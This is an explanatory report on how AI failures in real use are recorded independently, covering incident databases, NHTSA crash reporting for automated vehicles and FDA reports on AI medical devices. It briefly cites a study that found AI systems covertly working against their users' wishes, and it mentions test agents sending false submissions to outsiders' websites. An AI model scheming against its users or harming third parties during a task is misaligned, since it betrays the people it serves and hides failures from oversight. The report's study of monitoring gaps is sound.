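# Independent observation of AI failures in real use: the mechanisms and the evidence on whether they work

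## What it takes to observe AI failures independently

AI systems fail in ordinary use. A chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, or a drafting tool produces a fake court ruling and a lawyer files it. The developer, which built the system, usually sees these failures most closely because the system runs on its computers and writes to its logs. The deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, puts the system to use and holds some of the evidence too. Everyone else learns only what the developer and deployer choose to release, unless someone can record failures without relying on them.

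An independent observer is someone who can record a failure without the developer's consent and whose record the developer cannot edit. Journalists, regulators, auditors, volunteers who keep databases and users who post their own conversations can all do this, with varying success. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that eight of the nine safety-critical American industries it examined, from aviation to pesticides, had reporting systems that went beyond independently kept databases. For AI, the public still has mainly databases of news stories.

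### What a developer sees and what it publishes

A developer chooses what to log, what to call a failure and what to publish, and it also misses some failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The difference is partly because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. A typical monitor raises an alarm when, for example, more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. If the model answers every request promptly but the answers are bad, such a monitor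 detects no failure, and often a user is the one who notices.

The 38.3% needs careful handling. Most of these incidents were outages, slowdowns and failed deployments; invalid output made up 14.5% of the severe cases that Chen and colleagues studied closely. Some of the people who raised the alarm were Microsoft's own staff. And a failure that neither a person nor a monitor noticed is missing from the percentage altogether. (So is the total: company policy kept the actual number of incidents out of the paper.)

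Monitoring has improved since then. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who screen conversations with automated classifiers as they happen and search the logs later. They still miss some harms because the effects are too spread out for any one company to see, and these are discovered only if the people affected complain.

Independent observers also need failures to be published, and they can learn very little about them from what listed companies must tell their shareholders. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents from public databases to the involved companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. In half the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk either before the incident or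 in its next filing. The omission rate was highest, at 98%, for harms to society at large, such as disinformation; for plain system failures it was a third. Companies write these filings for investors, so an omission need not break any rule, and the sample excludes firms that were private, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies that collect data on their AI failures have a reason not to share it. In the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), director of the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, points out that a company needs a catalogue of its accidents to improve its products, and that the same information bears on its legal liability for those accidents.

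Independent observers still need developers' data. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on the social network X for signs of AI systems covertly working against their users' wishes. It found many, but could not determine the true rate without the developers' internal monitoring data.

### Failures, incidents and tests

Public records mostly list incidents, which are broadly events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Some failures are not incidents, such as a wrong answer that nobody relies on. An incident can also happen without a failure, as when software clones a voice exactly as a swindler asked and the swindler uses it to trick someone into sending money.

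The main databases define an AI incident differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose monitor gathers AI stories from the world's news, requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard", according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The AIAAIC Repository also includes potential harm but covers only an event that "becomes public", in the wording that Sidhu and colleagues quote.

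Suppose a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade a woman to transfer her savings, but a bank clerk stops her. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database would classify it as an incident, while the OECD's definitions would make it a hazard. If a robot detects its own erratic movement and shuts down, the AI Incident Database will usually leave it out, because its editors look for cases where something outside the system prevented the harm. Reporting laws use even narrower definitions. No one has settled whether a fault that recurs in a thousand conversations counts as one incident or a thousand, either, so the totals of two databases are hardly comparable.

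Failures provoked in tests should be counted separately from failures in real use. Testers choose the prompts, often the most hostile available, so the share that succeed shows how a system can fail but is little evidence of how often it fails with ordinary users. Atherton and McGregor therefore exclude errors that stay within testing and have no consequential use. Some tests still enter the AI Incident Database. Of twelve 2025 entries that matched a search for chatbots and self-harm, three described safety tests.

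Independent observation is weakest when developers use their own AI systems internally. Developers run agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, on their own work and in their own experiments. An agent that wrecks a file on the developer's server affects only the developer. But if it sends a false form to somebody else's website, it affects a person who never agreed to take part, and the event belongs with failures in real use even if the run began as a test. The published definitions allow this. The OECD includes harm that arises from the "development" of a system, and the AI Incident Database does not exclude tests that have real consequences. The owner of the website may notice only an unusual visitor, while only the developer knows that the visitor was an agent and how many such runs there were.

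### From failure to public record

The public can read about an AI failure only after five steps: the failure occurs, someone notices it, someone attributes it to AI, someone reports it, and someone publishes the report. Attribution means establishing that an AI system was responsible, and which one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process and adds two more reasons a failure might not reach publication: the evidence may not survive, and the report may not fit a database's definitions.

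A developer can control any of these steps. It influences how many failures occur by deciding who gets the system and with what safeguards. It also decides how much of the system's activity users can see, which affects what they can notice. Attribution often depends on which version of a model was running and what it did, and the developer holds the logs that would settle this. Contracts can prevent witnesses from reporting what they saw, and according to *Scheming in the wild*, confidentiality already keeps some professional programmers from sharing transcripts. If a complaint goes only to the developer, the developer decides when to make it public.

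Independence is a matter of degree. California requires companies that test driverless cars on its roads to report each collision within ten days. The company writes the report, but the state decides what it must include and penalizes companies that don't file one. A newspaper reporter can publish without anyone's permission but may still have to rely on the company to learn what caused the crash.

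### Why a count of records misleads

All the failures of a given kind of system, in a given use and period, make up the failure population, whether or not anyone recorded them. The part that some observer did record is the failure sample, and its share of the population is that observer's capture fraction. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, such as miles driven or conversations held. The number of records is then a product:

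records = exposure × failure rate × probability noticed × probability attributed × probability reported

Each probability applies only to failures that passed the previous step, and the last one also covers publication. Multiplying exposure by the failure rate gives the failure population. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the capture fraction.

A hypothetical system has 10 million uses in its first year and fails once per 10,000 uses. In the second year, its use triples, its failure rate halves, and the probability that someone reports an attributed failure doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

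| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | × 0.5 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Capture fraction | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5% | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% | × 2 |
| Records | 50 | 150 | × 3 |

Records triple even though the system has become twice as safe per use. The world is still worse off overall, because there are 500 more failures than the year before. A reader who sees only the jump from 50 to 150 records cannot rule out that use and reporting stayed the same and the system became three times as dangerous.

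Recorded chatbot incidents have risen while the rate of harm may have fallen. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to a third. Over the same period, individual cases in the AI Incident Database rose from two to six. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's published figures to every other company's chatbots, and the study's uncertainty model gave only a 58.6% probability that harm per conversation fell while exposure grew. The analysis also depended heavily on a developer, since without OpenAI's figures there would have been almost nothing to calculate with.

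An observer who captures only some failures can still measure the trend if the fraction captured stays constant. If it is always 5%, for example, the bias cancels when one year's count is divided by another's. Mengesha and colleagues rely partly on this. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing effects that change the fraction. Public attention brings in more reports as AI spreads, while familiarity makes each new failure less newsworthy. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. Whichever is stronger, the trend in recorded failures partly reflects changes in the fraction captured.

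An average capture fraction also hides selection, which is any process that makes some failures more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 failures in year one were dramatic and 900 were dull. If observers caught 41% of the dramatic failures and 1% of the dull ones, they would again have 50 records, but 82% of those records would be of dramatic failures, compared with 10% of all failures. Real records have a similar bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, warns that its sources favour acute and legally visible events. A child's gradual slide into dependence on a chatbot seldom produces a specific event to report.

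### Five tests of a record

The first requirement is coverage, because a record that captures few failures, or only one kind, supports few conclusions. High coverage is possible in aviation, where Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US regulator, through one main reporting system and at least ten others. Coverage of AI incidents is far lower. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database with California's compulsory collision reports from 2019 to early 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had as many as 22. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). They cover slightly different sets of cars, which explains some of the mismatch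 but probably not most of it.

Accuracy asks whether the recorded events happened as described and whether the attribution is right. Editors of the AI Incident Database record public allegations and do not judge each one, and the OECD does not verify the news stories it collects. Speed matters because a fault that stays hidden goes on doing damage. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used, driverless-car incidents took 170 days on average to be reported, against a median of one day for deepfakes after 2021. (A few very late reports can drag an average up, so the real contrast may be smaller.)

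Observers need to know how much a system is used to turn a count of failures into a rate. California also collects the miles that driverless cars travel, and Abraham and colleagues used those figures to show that the incident rate per mile fell from late 2020 to late 2024 while the number of incidents stayed flat. The fall in the rate was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The last test, and the hardest to apply, is whether anything became safer as a result. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies narrowed the error gaps in their systems after an independent audit published them. They also list repairs, such as the safeguards Snap added to its My AI chatbot, that they attribute to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure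 itself. Crediting a record of failures with an improvement requires comparing failure rates before and after, with the same fraction of failures captured both times. A new reporting system tends to distort that comparison, because people report more failures once they have somewhere to report them.

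## Crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies that build or run automated vehicles on American roads to report crashes to it under a rule called the Standing General Order. NHTSA first served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and it now names 106. The companies write the reports themselves, so the independence of this record depends on whether NHTSA can catch a report that is false, late or missing.

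### What companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, or driverless system for short, does all the driving in at least some conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

A crash counts if the system was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended, so companies can't leave out a crash just because the system handed control back to the driver at the last second. If the car's braking allegedly made another car crash, the company must report that crash even if its own car touched nothing. The duty to report begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts.

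The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and relaxed several requirements.

| What happened | Until June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| An airbag inflated | Within five days | Within five days |
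| A vehicle needed towing | Within five days | Within five days for driverless systems; no report for driver assistance |
| Any other crash of a driverless system | Monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| No crash that month | A report confirming this | No report |

If another car taps a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, the company no longer has to report it, so a fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 may reflect only the new threshold. NHTSA defended the longer deadline in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), its application to renew the paperwork approval for the order. It argued that the one-day rule had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA itself often took several days to follow up. The agency received 14 public comments, several of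 which proposed changes, and kept the order as it was. The order runs until April 2028.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and any part of the written account of the crash. NHTSA withholds the information while its lawyers consider the request. An outside investigator would want all three items to work out why a car crashed.

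### Why makers' counts are not comparable

A company has to report only the crashes it knows about. Robotaxis send their operators detailed sensor data almost at once. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the makers' access to data varies widely. Some makers receive telemetry, data the car transmits automatically, within moments of a crash. Others may not learn of a crash unless a customer contacts them, perhaps weeks later, and the customer may not mention that the system was on.

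Suppose two makers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 90 through telemetry and the other learns of 20 through complaints. The second maker would look more than four times as safe, although the only difference is the share of crashes each maker learns about.

Tesla had reported more than 2,300 crashes by about August 2025 and accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal crashes reported under the order, according to *Tesla autopilot fsd crash report delay nhtsa*, an unofficial copy of a Verge news story. Tesla's cars transmit a lot of data and its customers use driver assistance heavily. Both would raise its count even if its system were no more dangerous than other companies' systems. Data collected under the order can't show whether it is more dangerous, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far these travel.

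In May 2026 NHTSA expected about 5,400 new reports a year on driverless systems and 3,700 on driver assistance, plus some 450 updates, though it considered the driver assistance forecast somewhat high. Millions of cars have driver assistance and only a few thousand are robotaxis, yet robotaxis and other driverless vehicles generate more reports. This is surely in part because their operators must report minor crashes and learn of nearly all of them.

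### From reports to investigations

NHTSA's analysts screen each report for signs of a defect. The agency estimates that three-quarters take 15 minutes and the rest take two hours. That adds up to about 6,600 hours a year, or the work of three or four people.

Some reports have contributed to recalls. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo over 22 incidents, drawing partly on the company's crash reports. A year later Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars, which had been prone to hitting gates and chains. (A software recall usually means an update, and the cars need not go to a garage.)

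In other cases NHTSA hears of the crash before the report arrives. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told the agency that day and filed its required report on January 28, according to the document NHTSA (2026) issued to open an investigation. One of NHTSA's arguments for dropping the one-day deadline was that most companies contact it immediately after a particularly noteworthy crash.

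### Cruise's omission and Tesla's delays

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, also contacted regulators quickly after its worst crash, but its first reports to NHTSA under the order described the collision and left out the most important fact, that the robotaxi had then dragged a pedestrian. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning.

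On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, suspended Cruise's permits. It accused the company of showing it footage from the car that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV had learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, and had then demanded the complete recording. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging.

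NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, about 1% of the maximum that the order now allows for a series of violations. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. California's utilities regulator collected another $112,500. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than these penalties, because it could no longer run its driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

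The crash happened on a city street and emergency services attended, but Cruise still held the decisive evidence. The authorities could correct the record because they had the power to demand the video and because they compared what they knew with each other.

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting on August 19, 2025, after noticing numerous reports about crashes that had happened several months earlier or more (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Companies had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of hearing about them. According to NHTSA, Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the others over time. The company blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The audit was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers,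 Stock Prices* (2026).

NHTSA can spot a late report by comparing the crash date with the filing date. If a company never files a report, NHTSA has to learn of the crash from a complaint, a police record or a news story. The Tesla audit is therefore good evidence that NHTSA checks the reports it receives, but weak evidence about how many are missing.

### The school bus recordings in Austin

School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out. State law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while children get on or off. If a robotaxi drives past without hitting anyone, the order does not require a report because no crash has occurred.

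NHTSA's first investigation of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses began with a media report about an incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency's opening document of October 17, lists that one media report and none from the manufacturer. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

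By then, Waymo's own monitoring had also detected a car passing a bus on September 22. In October its engineers traced an increase in such events to new software. The company explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that this software used a different method to predict what other road users would do. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and drove it on to clear the path. Waymo decided on a repair on October 30 and installed it across the fleet between November 5 and 17.

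Austin ISD continued to count violations. Its November 20 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five happened after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout took until November 17. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

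Four days after the letter, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, cited the 19 incidents in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), and asked whether the company planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall on December 2, and the company filed it on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles. The filing mentions 12 citations, all from before November 15, and no collisions.

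The district's count probably contributed more to the recall than to the repair, which Waymo had chosen three weeks before the letter. The recall didn't change the cars, which already had the new software, but it put on public record Waymo's description of the defect and the date by which the company said it had finished the repair. Anyone who recorded a violation after that date could use it to test the company's claim.

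The cameras soon provided such a test. By mid-January 2026 the district's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened an inquiry that month. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives its preliminary findings on a January 12 incident. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This fault differs from the one in the recall, and repairing the car's predictions would not have prevented it.

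On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo responded that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

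The fact that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the repair does not show that the repair had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. If NHTSA's count extends to November 2026, it covers roughly four times as many school weeks after the repair as before it. Violations per week could then have fallen by almost three-quarters, and most incidents would still have come after the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked both Waymo's own count and the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot work out the rate. The Austin figures up to January could not have produced a majority after the repair, so NHTSA must have counted many incidents from later months, other cities or Waymo's own data.

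It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Waymo told CBS News that they are better, and pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the two counts are not comparable. Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety researcher, calls Waymo's record "shockingly bad compared to human drivers" in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (2026). In the January 12 incident, five human drivers passed the same bus, but a fair comparison would need the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus.

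### Crash rates per mile

Serious crashes are easier to compare with human driving, because both police and companies record them and there are good estimates of the miles driven. The usual measure is the number of crashes of a given severity per million miles. For driverless cars, the crash counts come from the reports to NHTSA. The mileage has to come from elsewhere, usually from figures that the company publishes or gives to a state regulator.

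Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published one such comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. The human rates came from police records for the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death. Such crashes are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. Waymo later extended the comparison to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported a reduction of 91%.

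Police never hear about many minor crashes involving human drivers, whereas Waymo must report even an alleged injury if the person goes to hospital, so uncorrected police data would make human drivers look too safe by comparison. For crashes with any injury, Kusano and colleagues divided the police-reported rate by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these crashes go unreported. For example, if police record 2 injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 0.8, the fleet's rate is 60% lower. The correction raises the human rate to 2.9, which makes the fleet's rate 73% lower. They made no such correction for serious injuries, so the 85% figure does not depend on it.

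Outsiders can check Waymo's crash count against NHTSA's published reports, but they mostly have to trust the company on its mileage. If a company overstated its mileage by 10%, its crash rate would look about 9% lower than it was. An error of that size is far too small to explain Waymo's advantage in serious crashes. The evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers is strong, even though it comes from Waymo. The June 2025 change in reporting thresholds should not affect this comparison much, because companies still have to report serious crashes. However, counts that include minor crashes are not comparable before and after the change.

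### Failures without a crash

A crash rate does not measure the harm a car causes by being in the wrong place. In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Still Has A Problem Stopping For School Buses* (2026) called the reaction overblown because the car moved after a few moments. A longer delay could be fatal, but the order would not require a report of that either.

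NHTSA can investigate such events when it learns of them in other ways. In September 2026 a petitioner sent it three videos as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones, and the agency opened a review on October 9 (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). On July 8 it had written to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the letter's examples include cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. NHTSA told the companies to make repairs a priority and threatened enforcement. But the letter did not extend the reporting duty to these events, so the agency still has no systematic count of them.

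California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on September 30, 2026, and most of the law takes effect on July 1, 2028. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), autonomous vehicle companies will have to keep records of crashes, stranded cars, obstructions and requests from emergency officials, and send them to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every quarter. The DMV must publish summary statistics for each company. When a car strands itself or blocks emergency access, the company must immediately send a technician who can move it.

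Cities and counties will also be able to sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The obstruction in the Austin ambulance case was much shorter than that, though a company would still have to record one like it. The companies will again write the record themselves, but fire departments and ambulance services keep their own dispatch logs, which could reveal obstructions that a company left out.

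## Injury and malfunction reports for AI medical devices

Driverless car companies write their own federal crash reports. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports from manufacturers and also from hospitals, which keep their own records of what happened to each patient.

By December 2025 the FDA had cleared 1,357 devices that use AI, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, and 78% of them were for radiology. The devices include both software, such as a program that marks possible tumours on a scan, and machines with AI built in. Researchers found evaluations of patient outcomes, such as deaths and readmissions, for only three of the 1,357, so most evidence of harm has to come from ordinary use.

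### Who has to report

The duties begin when the manufacturer or hospital becomes aware of an event. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets them out as follows.

| Who | What happened | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | A malfunction would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
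| Manufacturer | An event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | A death that may be related to a device | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury that may be related to a device | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A malfunction that hurt nobody | No duty to report | None |

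Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties as hospitals, but doctors' offices have none. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

When a device seriously injures a patient, the hospital normally tells the manufacturer, and the manufacturer tells the FDA. More than 95% of the reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of the deaths and serious injuries they reported. This could reveal that a manufacturer failed to pass on a report, though perhaps many months later.

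The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. The agency planned to replace MAUDE in May 2026 with a system that also covers drugs, vaccines and food, but in July it still described the change as under way. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the new system gives the public access to device reports back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covers only the last decade.

### Why a wrong prediction is harder to report than a broken part

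A surgeon who removes a cracked hip implant can see the damage and identify the maker. But if a program marks a scan as clear and the patient learns of a cancer a year later at another hospital, the new doctor would have to suspect the old scan and find out that software had helped to read it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to connect the harm with a device and not knowing how to report among the reasons that device injuries go unreported.

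A doctor who knows that the software was wrong may still have nothing to report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. This is not necessarily a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the program gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. The reporting system collects one case at a time, and no single case can reveal this error.

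The same problem arises when a hospital uses a program on patients unlike those in its training data, and the error rate gradually rises without any single event that anyone would call a malfunction. Doctors may also find a program so unhelpful that they ignore it, and then nobody has a reason to file a report.

The FDA's codes for device problems reflect the system's origins in hardware. According to openFDA, the agency's public data service, the most common code in reports received between April 29 and August 27, 2026 was for an implant that fails to fuse with the bone. It was used 172,790 times, while "Computer Software Problem" was used 11,850 times. Reporters can record a wrong output under the second most common code, which covers incorrect or imprecise results. But no code is specific to AI, so researchers have to search for AI devices by name and sort the results by hand, as *Current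 challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

Few injury and malfunction reports involve AI medical devices. Reuters found at least 1,401 from 2021 to October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026), while manufacturers file more than a million reports a year on medical devices of all kinds.

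Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 63% of the reports, and neither is what most people picture as medical AI: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, and a blood glucose meter with a phone app. (Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but their own table puts the four most-reported product types at 82%.)

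As with car makers' crash reports, the count is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is. Many of the glucose meter reports describe user mistakes, such as testing with an expired strip. A platform for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

The categories are unreliable too. The only two reports filed as deaths concerned users of the glucose meter, and neither family linked the death to the device. HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow in the heart from scans, filed an injury report after a patient with a negative result turned out to need urgent treatment. The company later traced the error to a human analyst. Outsiders can do little to check such an explanation because the reports omit so much. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 32% lacked a date, compared with 22% of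 reports for medical devices in general.

An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), examined how often AI was involved. Of 429 reports on AI devices, 108 (25%) described a problem that might have come from the AI, and 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. The AI's share could therefore be as high as 60%. The remaining reports presumably concerned the surrounding equipment, as when a mammography machine's arm moves unexpectedly.

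In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024, using MAUDE and the safety notices that regulators in 18 European countries publish. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices, but 22 of those had been recalled. MAUDE had reports on only 14 of the 43 recalled devices in the full set.

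This is the best evidence that MAUDE misses faults in AI devices, though it doesn't show how many injuries MAUDE misses. A manufacturer that finds a fault in its own tests and recalls the device before anyone is hurt may have no event to report, and that would be a success. Searching by name probably also missed some reports. Devices that appeared in both sources were much more likely to have been recalled (8 of 16), but this is partly circular, because manufacturers issue the European notices to announce corrections.

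*Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that runs its own database of medical devices, lists ten types of stand-alone AI software, covering 244 devices, with no injury or malfunction reports and no recalls. The ten types include programs that look for cancers and fractures. Babic and colleagues did find two reports on one of the types, software that flags scans for a radiologist to read first. Even so, two reports are implausibly few, because every program of this kind misses some disease.

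Hardian Health concludes that users and manufacturers aren't reporting problems. That is probably much of the explanation, but some errors may legally stay out of MAUDE. A radiologist usually reads the same scan and may catch what the software missed, and a manufacturer can argue that a miss within the software's stated error rate is not a malfunction. Manufacturers that look for problems do find them. The maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning program, reported more than 90 issues itself, most of them small.

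### The sinus surgery reports

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the FDA had received eight reports on TruDi in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 in the four years after it. According to the later reports, at least ten people were injured. Two patients allegedly suffered strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. Acclarent denies their allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the product in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury, and that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong.

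The number of reports per year rose about ninefold. Some or all of the rise could come from wider use of TruDi, which the reports don't measure, or from publicity around the lawsuits.

It is also unclear whether the AI was at fault. Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon picks. Most of the alleged errors concerned the position of the instruments, which TruDi tracked before it had AI. The reports justify an investigation, but it would need the number of operations before and after the AI was added, and the software's logs from the operations that went wrong.

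### Misfiled, late and bundled reports

Some deaths are reported to the FDA under another category, such as injury or malfunction. For *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse* (2021), researchers searched reports from 1991 to 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired" and then read samples themselves. They estimated that 17% of deaths, about 31,600 reports, were filed this way. The FDA routinely reviews every report filed as a death, but not every report in the other categories.

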